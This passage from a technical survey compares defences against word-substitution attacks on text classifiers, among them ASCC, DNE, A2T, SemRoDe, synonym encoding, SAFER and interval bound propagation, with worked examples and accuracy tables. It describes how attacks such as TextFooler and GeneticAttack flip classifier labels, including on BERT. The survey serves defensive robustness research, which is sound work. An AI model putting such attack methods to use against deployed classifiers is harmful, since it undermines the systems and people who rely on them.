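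Dong and colleagues tested balls with radii from 0.1 to 1 around each word and reported the best result. An LSTM trained this way on IMDB was 20.1% accurate under GeneticAttack, compared with 1.0% after ordinary training. GeneticAttack repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging texts found so far.

### ASCC: searching the hull of a word's synonyms

Dong and colleagues' method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), replaces the ball with the convex hull of a word's substitution set. The hull is the smallest region that contains all the vectors in the set, including the word's own, and the straight line between any two points in the region. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the vectors.

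Suppose "nice" has the embedding (1, 1) and three synonyms: "pleasant" at (0, 0), "decent" at (4, 0) and "lovely" at (0, 3). The hull is the triangle with the synonyms at its corners, which contains "nice" and has an area of 6. The smallest upright rectangle around the same points has an area of 12, and the smallest circle about 19.6.

When real word vectors were projected onto two dimensions, the hull covered on average 29.2% of the rectangle's area and 8.4% of the circle's. The difference is far greater in the full embedding space, because the hull of six vectors has at most five dimensions, while the space has several hundred.

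Any point in the hull is a weighted average of the vectors in the set. With $v_{ij}$ for the vector of the $j$-th allowed word at position $i$, ASCC writes the altered embedding as

$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{u_{ik}}}$$

The search can set the numbers $u_{ij}$ to any value without leaving the hull, because the softmax in the second formula turns them into positive weights that sum to 1.

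As an example of the search, suppose the classifier's margin, the correct label's logit minus the other label's, is $0.8\,r^2 - 1$, where $r$ is the distance from the point (3, 0.75). The classifier picks the wrong label when the margin is negative.

| Point | Position | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | (0, 3) | 10.25 |
| "pleasant" | (0, 0) | 6.65 |
| "nice" | (1, 1) | 2.25 |
| "decent" | (4, 0) | 0.25 |
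| Worst point in the hull | (3, 0.75) | −1 |

The search starts with equal weights on all four words, which puts the mixture at their average, (1.25, 1), where the margin is 1.5. One gradient step of size 1 on the $u$ values raises the weight of "decent" from 0.25 to 0.82. This moves the mixture to (3.38, 0.20) and lowers the margin to −0.65. Further steps lead to the worst point, a mixture of three parts "decent" and one part "lovely".

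No attacker can submit that mixture. The nearest word, "decent", is 1.25 away, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Training on the worst point would therefore correct a mistake that no real substitution causes.

ASCC discourages such mixtures by penalising the entropy of the weights, $H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \ln w_{ij}$, which is 0 when one word has all the weight and largest when all the weights are equal. At the worst point, the entropy is 0.56. If the search maximises the negative margin minus 3 times the entropy, the worst point scores 1 − 1.69 = −0.69 and "decent" scores −0.25, so the search returns the real word.

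The full method chooses the weights for all positions together. Its search maximises

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat{v})\big) - \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the label probabilities for the altered text differ from those for the original, and $n$ is the number of words. Training then updates the model to reduce this divergence along with the ordinary loss on the original text. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\beta$ to 4, and run ten search steps for every update.

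Searching all positions at once helps find combinations that a greedy search misses, such as replacing both features in the earlier either-or model. If the search starts with each feature half replaced, the gradient for each is 0.5, so the search lowers both and finds the damaging pair.

The entropy penalty made the biggest difference against PWWS. Under this attack, a convolutional network on IMDB was 61.6% accurate without the penalty and 75.7% accurate with $\alpha = 10$. Raising $\alpha$ to 15 increased accuracy under PWWS to 78.3% but reduced it under GeneticAttack from 78.2% to 76.1%. Dong and colleagues explain that too much weight on sparsity keeps the search from finding strong alterations. This is plausible, because the entropy rises steeply as soon as the weights spread beyond a single word, so a search that reaches a harmless synonym may get stuck there.

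Much of the benefit comes from the word vectors. Every word with a positive weight contributes to the altered embedding, so each update adjusts the vectors of all the synonyms together. When Dong and colleagues froze the vectors from an ASCC-trained LSTM and trained a new LSTM on them normally, the new model kept 73.4% accuracy under GeneticAttack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM using GloVe vectors. A convolutional network using the ASCC-trained vectors kept 71.9%.

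The results on BERT are more mixed. Training with ASCC raised accuracy under GeneticAttack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%. The much simpler LSTM trained with ASCC reached 82.5% on unaltered reviews, so BERT lost the higher accuracy that normally justifies using it.

By the earlier rough count, ten search steps and one update take about 11 times as much computation as an ordinary training step, compared with three times for a gradient penalty. On one GTX 1080 graphics card, training took about two hours for the LSTM on IMDB and 12 to 15 hours for the two simple models on SNLI.

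### DNE: sampling the hull before searching it

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) uses the same kind of region but starts from random points. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, a different group from the one behind IGSG, train in four steps:

1. For each word, collect its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms.
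2. Draw random weights for these words from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to 1, and mix their embeddings accordingly.
3. Move the weights several small steps in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct label.
4. Train on the mixtures from every step, updating the embeddings of all the words involved.

The distribution's parameters control how sparse the weights are. Small values put nearly all the weight on one word, much like a real substitution, while large values give something close to the average of the whole set. DNE thus starts near real words without an entropy penalty. Dong and colleagues object that the gradient steps may lose this sparsity, whereas ASCC enforces it throughout the search.

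DNE includes the second ring of synonyms because it also uses random mixtures at prediction time. It averages the classifier's outputs over 16 mixed copies of the text, giving confident outputs more weight. If an attacker has replaced "nice" with "decent", these copies mix "decent" with its own synonyms, some of which may lie outside the hull for "nice". Training on the larger hull prepares the model for such mixtures.

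In a test on IMDB, removing this second ring lowered accuracy under GeneticAttack the most, by 45.0 points from 75.4%. Removing the gradient search lowered it by 34.6 points, updating only the original word's embedding by 12.8, and using a single copy at prediction time by 9.4.

Synonyms of synonyms drift from the original meaning, so DNE gives them less weight. Raising their relative weight from 0.02 to 0.5 in one configuration increased accuracy under GeneticAttack from 75.6% to 78.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 85.6% to 81.6%.

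ASCC and DNE use synonym sets based on the same published neighbour lists, and both papers report results for an LSTM on 1,000 attacked IMDB reviews. The table lists GeneticAttack with and without its optional language model, which removes substitutes that don't fit the context, about 65% on average.

| Paper | Training | Unaltered text | PWWS | GeneticAttack, filtered | GeneticAttack, unfiltered |
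|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary | 88.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% | – |
| | Ball around each word | 84.6% | 11.7% | 20.1% | – |
| | Swaps chosen by HotFlip's estimate | 83.2% | 66.7% | 72.5% | – |
| | ASCC | 82.5% | 77.1% | 79.0% | 76.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| | Random synonyms | 89.7% | 37.7% | 40.5% | 8.1% |
| | Adversarial examples | 85.6% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 32.0% |
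| | DNE | 88.2% | 82.3% | 80.5% | 77.2% |

Training with HotFlip's estimate works surprisingly well for the LSTM, but a convolutional network trained this way kept only 51.2% accuracy under GeneticAttack, compared with 78.2% for one trained with ASCC. DNE's clearest advantage over ASCC is its accuracy on unaltered reviews, 88.2% against 82.5%, but the two LSTMs differ in architecture and settings, and DNE runs the classifier 16 times for every prediction. Its random copies also add noise to the scores that an attack relies on, which may explain some of its resistance.

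DNE reduced BERT's accuracy on unaltered text less than ASCC did, though on a different task. On SNLI, DNE lowered that accuracy from 90.5% to 89.3% and raised accuracy under unfiltered GeneticAttack from 19.9% to 61.6%. Training on adversarial examples achieved much of the same gain without DNE, with 89.4% accuracy on unaltered text and 58.2% under attack.

### A2T: real words ranked by gradient

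Mixtures of embeddings are awkward for models that split words into pieces, because a word and its synonym may have different numbers of pieces. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces Attacking to Training (A2T), which avoids this problem by substituting only real words. A2T adapts TextFooler for use during training by reducing the computation it needs.

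TextFooler needs one forward pass per word to find the influential ones. A2T ranks all the words with a single forward and backward pass, scoring word $i$ by the summed absolute gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding $e_i$:

$$I_i = \Big\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \Big\|_1$$

When a word is split into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces. It then tries neighbours with the same part of speech from counter-fitted vectors, in order of rank. It checks sentence similarity with a small DistilBERT model instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which needs ten times the memory.

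The attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to replace first, then runs forward passes to measure the effect of each substitute. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the new ranking cut TextFooler's running time from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988 seconds.

Even so, six seconds per review is too slow to run the attack at every training step. Yoo and Qi therefore generate the adversarial texts before each pass through the data, and stop once they have enough to equal 20% of the training set. For 20,000 reviews, reaching that limit takes 4,000 successful attacks, or at least 6.7 hours at this speed on one machine. The model then trains on the original and altered texts with equal weight. Attacking a larger share of the data didn't make the model more robust.

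Yoo and Qi report attack success rates, where lower is better. The table gives these rates for BERT on IMDB and on MR, the dataset of short film-review sentences. PSO searches with a swarm of candidate texts.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, A2T | MR, ordinary | MR, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | counter-fitted vectors | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
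| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| PSO | HowNet | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| BAE | BERT | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%. Assuming the attacks skip reviews the model already misclassifies, adversarial accuracy rose from about 54% to 82% under A2T's own attack, but only from 14% to 32% under TextFooler. The protection on MR was weak against every attack except A2T and, to a lesser extent, PSO.

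Models look much more robust when tested on adversarial examples made for another model than when attacked directly. The A2T-trained model correctly classified 94.0% of the altered IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary model. When TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it still succeeded 66.0% of the time.

A variant that takes its substitutes from a masked language model lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 93.97% to 93.05% on IMDB and from 90.29% to 87.87% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that these substitutes often change the meaning, which agrees with the human judgments described earlier.

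### SemRoDe: bringing altered texts back to the originals

After A2T training, BERT's internal representation of an adversarial text lies closer to that of the original. SemRoDe makes this closeness an explicit goal. Formento and colleagues found that adversarial texts form separate clusters in the representation that feeds BERT's final layer, so they add a penalty on the distance between the two groups:

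$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \Big\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \varphi(h_k) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \varphi(\tilde{h}_k) \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k$ and $\tilde{h}_k$ are the representations of $m$ original and $m$ altered texts, and $\varphi$ maps them into a space where differences between the groups appear as differences between their averages. The penalty estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

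The method attacks 10% of the training texts once, at the start, and reuses the resulting adversarial texts. Regenerating them during training brought no significant improvement. The table shows BERT's adversarial accuracy on MR. Formento and colleagues ran all the compared methods. FreeLB++ is FreeLB with a larger ball. The last column shows the total time for generating adversarial texts and training, relative to ordinary training.

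| Training | Unaltered text | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 5.8% | 1 |
| TextFooler's texts added to the data | 85.6% | 11.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 4.0% | 2.4 |
| A2T | 86.8% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 32.6% | 3.8% | 9.1 |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 16.4% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 3.8% | 12.7 |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler's texts | 85.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 3.4 |
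| SemRoDe with PWWS's texts | 86.0% | 38.2% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 28.2% | – |

SemRoDe beats the compared methods by a wide margin under every attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. The gains are larger for RoBERTa, whose accuracy under TextFooler rises from 12.0% to 54.8%. A2T's poor results on MR are consistent with its own paper, although it might have done better on long reviews. A2T's training time also depends partly on settings, because it generates new adversarial texts before every pass through the data, while SemRoDe generates them only once. An accuracy of 39.0% still means that TextFooler flips more than half of the labels that the model gets right.

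The penalty ignores labels, so it isn't obvious why it works so well. Suppose favourable reviews have the representation +1 and unfavourable ones −1, in equal numbers. An attack that swaps the two leaves the collection as a whole unchanged, so the penalty is zero even though every review is misclassified. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that treating the classes together may limit robustness. The choice of distance also matters a great deal. Replacing MMD with a plain Euclidean distance gave 8.0% under TextFooler, which is worse than ordinary training.

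### Recent penalties that don't need synonyms

Two newer methods return to penalties without attacks. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, derive an upper limit $M_{ij}$ on how steeply output $i$ can change with input coordinate $j$ anywhere in the input region. Training adds the sum of these limits to the loss. For a shift $\delta$ of the embeddings, they guarantee that

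$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j|$$

$M_{ij}$ holds everywhere, so a model can't lower this growth bound by becoming flat only at the training words, as it could lower a penalty on the gradient at a single point. Bouri and Saoud derive the limits for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of sequence model, but not for transformers such as BERT. They report adversarial robustness up to 8.8% better than existing defences.

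Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise limits $T_{ijk}$ on the second derivatives, to keep the gradient itself from changing quickly. They report up to 23.4% higher certified accuracy than earlier methods, and state that the change in output is at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\, |\delta_j|\, |\delta_k|$$

However, if $M$ holds everywhere, the first sum is already a valid limit, and adding the second can only loosen it. For $F(e) = e^2$ between 0 and 1, the first derivative is at most 2 and the second is 2, so the first sum gives a limit of 2 and both together give 3, while the true change is 1. Any improvement must therefore come from how the extra penalty changes the trained model.

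Neither penalty distinguishes a step towards a synonym from a step towards an antonym, and IGSG's penalty also ignores similarity between values. A training method for text can use similarity to determine which differences the classifier should ignore. For example, ASCC trains the classifier to give similar outputs between "decent" and "lovely" in the triangle for "nice", but lets it respond differently to "nasty", which lies outside the triangle. ASCC also evaluates the model at the altered points, so it accounts for curvature and interactions between words.

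Most of these methods use similarity only to decide whether a substitute is allowed, so a barely acceptable substitute counts as much as a perfect one. The exception is DNE, which gives less weight to synonyms of synonyms than to direct synonyms.

### Attackers who use other words

This approach's dependence on a list of similar words is also its main weakness. Bouri and Saoud object that many defences with guarantees assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, while a real attacker can use any words.

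Suppose another thesaurus also lists "agreeable" as a synonym of "nice", with the embedding (3, 2). This point lies outside the triangle, so a model trained perfectly on the hull may still misclassify it. The rectangle and the circle both contain it. The hull's tight fit excludes irrelevant points from training, but it can also exclude synonyms missing from the list.

Such gaps are common. Formento and colleagues compared the substitutes that different sources offer for the same word. On average, the substitutes from counter-fitted vectors had a Jaccard overlap of only 1.6% with those from WordNet, 3.6% with those from a masked language model and 10.4% with those from GloVe. The main experiments on ASCC and DNE don't test this problem, because they used the same sets of substitutes for training and attacks.

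The A2T and SemRoDe experiments suggest that training on synonyms from one source can also protect against attacks that use another. A2T trains on neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings, yet on IMDB it reduced the success of PWWS, which uses WordNet, by 16.6 points and that of PSO, which uses HowNet, by 27.3. TextFooler draws its words from the same source as A2T, but its success fell by only 19.0 points, evidently because its looser filters allowed many substitutes that A2T had not used in training.

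For SemRoDe, the source of the training texts hardly mattered. The BERT models trained on TextFooler's and PWWS's texts differ by at most 1.2 points under any of the four attacks. One possible reason is that all these attacks target the same influential words, so a model that learns to rely less on those words gains some protection against any replacement. Using random synonyms and masked words as controls could test this explanation.

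SemRoDe's four test attacks all use a similar greedy search, however, and newer defences are often tested against a narrow selection too. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), whose defence removes principal components from each text's representation, uses only TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS because the TextAttack library has limited support for newer attacks. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), on detectors of machine-written text, uses a wider range of eight attacks, including A2T and several from 2024.

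## Merging synonyms, averaging over them and proving robustness

ASCC and DNE search for damaging mixtures of synonyms and train on what they find, so a combination that the search misses can still flip the label. Some other defences need no search. A classifier can treat "nice" and "decent" as the same word, so that an attacker gains nothing by swapping them. It can also take a vote over many randomly reworded copies of the text, so that a swap changes only some of the votes. Simple arithmetic can also give a lower bound on the correct label's lead across all allowed swaps at once, and if that bound is positive, none of them can flip the label.

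### Giving synonyms the same code

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, put a lookup table in front of an ordinary classifier. Their Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) replaces every word in a cluster of synonyms with the same word, the cluster's code, and then trains the classifier on the encoded text in the usual way. It builds the table as follows:

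1. Go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent.
2. For a word that has no code yet, collect up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 among counter-fitted vectors.
3. If any of these neighbours has a code, give the word the code of the nearest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
4. Pass the code on to every neighbour that still lacks one.

The table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews. Each attack used only 200 reviews per model, so differences of a few points mean little.

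| Model | Training | Unaltered text | PWWS | GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Ordinary | 88.7% | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| | SEM | 86.8% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 87.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| | SEM | 86.8% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| BERT | Ordinary | 92.3% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| | SEM | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

SEM lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0.5 to 2.8 points across these reviews, AG News and a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers. It doesn't require attacks during training or changes to the network.

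The clusters depend on the order in which SEM visits the words. Suppose four words lie on a line at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. If SEM visits the word at 0.4 first, it gives the words at 0 and 0.8 the same code, and the word at 1.2 then gets that code too because it is close to the word at 0.8. The classifier can no longer distinguish the two outermost words, although they are 1.2 apart, more than twice the distance permitted between synonyms. If SEM visits the words at 0 and 1.2 first, each starts its own cluster. The words at 0.4 and 0.8 then have different codes, and an attacker can still exchange them. Wang and colleagues found that SEM was considerably less robust on IMDB when it visited words in random order than when it visited them in order of frequency.

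Giving the same code to all words linked by a chain of neighbours would close these gaps. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that 19,122 words in a 50,000-word vocabulary would then share one code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier using these codes would resist every synonym swap but couldn't tell "good" from "bad".

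To address the concern about lost distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in each AG News item with arbitrary words, and an ordinary convolutional network lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. This is weak evidence because a news item contains many clues to its topic and random replacements rarely remove them all, whereas a merged code removes the same distinction from every text. The small loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews is better evidence that SEM keeps most of the information these tasks require. Accuracy could fall more on a task that depends on finer differences, such as telling a four-star review from a five-star one.

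Wang and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors to build the synonym sets for all the methods they compared, so their results, like those for ASCC and DNE, give little information about attackers who use another thesaurus.

### SAFER: voting over reworded copies

*SAFER* classifies the randomly substituted copies described earlier and returns the most common label. The attacker may replace a word only with a close synonym, but the random substitutes come from a wider list of up to 100 of the nearest words connected to the original by a chain of synonyms.

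If an attacker replaces a word, the copies draw from the new word's list instead. The two lists usually overlap, which limits how far the vote can move. Let $q_j$ be the smallest share of word $j$'s list that survives when one of its synonyms takes its place. If the attacker may replace $R$ words, the method multiplies the $R$ smallest of these shares to get

$$q = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_j$$

No attack can change any label's share of the votes by more than $q$. In the worst case the correct label loses $q$ and its strongest rival gains $q$, so the prediction is certain to hold if

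$$v_y - v_b - 2q > 0$$

where $v_y$ is the correct label's share of the votes on the original text and $v_b$ is the rival's.

For example, suppose an attacker may replace three words, and each word's list keeps at least 95% of its members under any swap. Then $q = 1 - 0.95^3 = 0.143$. If the vote is 80% to 20%, the left side is 0.6 − 0.286 = 0.314, so the label is provably safe. With fifteen such words, $q$ rises to 0.54, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough to prove the label safe.

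Long reviews can still pass because many words have a full overlap. A word without synonyms can't change. In a connected group of at most 100 words, every word has the same list, so swaps within the group don't affect the vote. For these words, voting gives the same protection as merging them into one code.

The maximum length of the lists controls a trade-off, shown here for a convolutional network on IMDB. The attacker may replace every word.

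| Maximum list length | Unaltered text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Short synonym lists overlap too little to support many proofs. Lengthening them increases the overlap but adds so many unrelated words that the altered copies of a text become hard to classify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) criticises SAFER for connecting unrelated words in this way, and reports a case where SAFER gained some robustness only by letting its accuracy on unaltered text fall from 96% to 82%.

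The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with BERT. With BERT, it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, while an ordinary BERT model kept only 20.1% accuracy under TextFooler attacks. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, its certified accuracy was only 24.92%, but the best other method tested reached 14.00%.

Vote shares are estimates from 5,000 copies of each text. With two labels, the estimated left side of the condition therefore has to exceed about 0.046, rather than zero, to keep the chance of a false certificate at or below 1%.

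Averaging predictions differs from averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad does, because the vote replaces the original classifier, and the proof applies only to the vote. A smoothed gradient leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged and only describes how steeply its output changes near the input. Predictions are also bounded, since each copy contributes one vote. If two pools of copies share 95% of their members, their vote shares can't differ by more than 5 percentage points, whatever the model predicts for the rest. Averaged gradients have no such limit, because a single copy outside the overlap could have a very large gradient.

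### Bounding every substitution at once

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range guaranteed to contain the classifier's output for every allowed substitution. For example, the word in a one-word text and its two synonyms might have one-number embeddings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The classifier computes the score $2e - 0.3$ from the embedding $e$ and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Since $e$ lies between 0.2 and 0.7, the score lies between 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. The whole range is above zero, which proves that the classifier predicts "positive" for all three words.

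For real embeddings, Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest value of each coordinate over a word's substitution set. These ranges form a box around the set, and each layer of the network turns ranges into new ranges. A positive weight keeps the lower and upper ends in order, while a negative weight swaps them. A unit that sets negative values to zero does so to each end of its range. Computing the ranges through the whole network takes about as much computation as two forward passes, even though the median IMDB review in their tests had $10^{31}$ altered versions.

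The computed ranges can be much wider than the true ones, because interval arithmetic treats units as independent even when they depend on the same word. Suppose two units both equal $e$ from the example above, and the next layer computes their difference plus 0.1. The result is always 0.1. But IBP uses only each unit's range, 0.2 to 0.7, so it gives a range from −0.4 to 0.6, which doesn't prove that the result is positive.

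The excess grows from layer to layer. Consider a network whose layers each turn a pair of values $(a, b)$ into

$$\left(\frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Two such layers give back the original pair, so after twelve layers the true ranges are the same as at the start. But IBP widens the ranges by a factor of 1.41 in every layer, so after twelve layers they are 64 times too wide. Real networks differ in the details but have the same problem. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that IBP gave no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with depth. Jia and colleagues suggest that their results with LSTMs were weaker for a similar reason, because the ranges get looser with each word the network processes.

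Training can make the ranges much tighter. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the ranges allow, and they gradually expand the boxes from a single point to full size. They also add a learned transformation of the pretrained word vectors before the boxes are computed, so that synonyms can move to positions where a box fits them closely. Without this step, certified accuracy on a validation set never exceeded 52.2%, about the same as guessing.

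On IMDB, the best convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, and GeneticAttack reduced its accuracy only to 75.0%. The true accuracy under the worst allowed substitutions must lie between these two figures, so the certified figure is at most 0.8 percentage points too low. Training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a simple model that sums word vectors had a certified accuracy of 72.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 83% to 79%.

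Training on random substitutions raised the convolutional network's accuracy under GeneticAttack to 35.2%, but IBP could certify only 0.3% of the reviews. The other reviews may still be robust, since IBP's ranges may be too wide for a network trained without IBP.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison on IMDB, IBP training and SEM gave a convolutional network almost the same accuracy under GeneticAttack (71.5% and 71.8%). On unaltered text, IBP training, which makes it possible to prove robustness, gave 78.6% accuracy, about eight points below SEM's 86.8%.

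### Limiting the number of substitutions

Jia and colleagues' boxes allow every word to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead cover up to a fixed number of changes. They take every version of the text with a single change and stretch it away from the original, multiplying its distance by that number. For example, suppose a text has two words, each with the embedding 0, and a substitute can change either embedding to 1. For two changes, the stretched versions are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The text with both words replaced, (1, 1), lies halfway between them, so the region spanned by the stretched versions and the original includes it.

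Huang and colleagues compared their method with the true worst case by testing every altered version, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews. The typing errors replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

| Allowed changes | Training | Unaltered text | HotFlip attack | All versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
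| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, up to 2 typing errors | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

After adversarial training against HotFlip, accuracy under three typing errors was 74.9% when HotFlip was also used for testing, but 25.8% when every perturbed version of each input was tested. For synonyms, the two accuracies differed by only 2.2 points, where there are far fewer combinations for the attack to miss.

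Word similarity also helps with the proofs. When Huang and colleagues switched from GloVe to counter-fitted vectors, synonyms moved closer together, which shrank the region around each text. IBP could then verify up to 33.2% more sentences for an ordinarily trained model and a single substitution. The models had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expect IBP's ranges to become looser in deeper networks.

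### Inserted, deleted and reordered words

After an insertion or deletion, the altered text no longer matches the original position by position. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) handles this by describing a text with two matrices, one for the word embeddings and one for their order. An insertion then adds a new embedding and changes the order, and a deletion replaces an embedding with zeros and moves it to the end.

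As in SAFER, the classifier votes over random copies, but the type of noise depends on the change:

- For synonyms, closer words are more likely replacements than distant ones.
- For reordering, words change places at random within groups.
- For insertion, the copies are shuffled and their embeddings receive Gaussian noise, because an inserted word can be any word at all.
- For deletion, each embedding is either kept or set to zero at random.

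The guarantee for synonyms takes similarity into account. A replacement by a word's nearest synonym counts as 1, by its fourth-nearest as 4, and the counts add up over the text. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the vote shares of the leading label and its strongest rival, and $\varepsilon$ for a setting that spreads the noise more widely when it is small, the prediction holds up to a total of

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\ -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln(1 - p_A + p_B)\right\}$$

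With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limit is 8.0. More distant synonyms use up more of this limit, so it covers eight replacements by nearest synonyms but only two by fourth-nearest ones.

For reordering, the limit is $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the shuffled groups. With groups of ten words and the same vote shares, the words' position shifts can total up to 8. Swapping two neighbouring words shifts each by one place, so the limit covers four separate swaps.

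Zhang and colleagues tested LSTM and BERT classifiers on AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five attacks, a 64% improvement over earlier methods. This figure is an average over particular attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of texts that SAFER or IBP proves safe against every allowed substitution.

### Counting edits to single characters

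The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. For example, "film" and "films" are at distance 1. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, which limits how much one such edit can change a convolutional classifier's output.

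Their limit $G$ is the product of one factor per layer. The first factor depends on the largest distance between any two character embeddings, and the others depend on the size of their layers' weights. If the correct label's score exceeds the next highest by a margin $m$, the prediction is safe for at least $m/G$ edits, rounded down. With a margin of 2.7 and $G = 1$, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.7, but three could change the prediction.

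During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding $G$ to the loss as a penalty, similar to the gradient penalties described earlier. On SST-2, one version of the penalty lowered $G$ from 129 to 8.8, but certified accuracy only rose from 0% to 0.1%. A stronger penalty produced a classifier with 57.5% accuracy on unaltered text, little better than the 55.7% from giving every sentence the same label. Dividing the layers' outputs gave 66.6% accuracy on unaltered text and 7.2% certified accuracy. Lowering a sensitivity measure can evidently leave a model far from provably robust, although it may have become more robust in ways that can't be proved with such a loose limit.

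For each dataset, the next table gives the LipsLev version with the highest certified accuracy for one edit. The figures for the fake-news dataset come from only 50 articles.

| Dataset | Unaltered text | One edit, all versions tested | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
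| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

On AG News, LipsLev computed a certificate in about 0.01 seconds, while testing every version with one edit took 29 seconds. However, it proved only 38.8% of the news items safe, when 62.1% were. Its accuracy on unaltered text is far below the 94.6% that Wang and colleagues report for BERT on the same dataset.

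LipsLev doesn't yet extend to models like BERT, because a transformer's output can change without limit relative to the change in its input, and a tokenizer may split a word into entirely different pieces after one typing error. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also presents LipsLev as a method for convolutional text classifiers.

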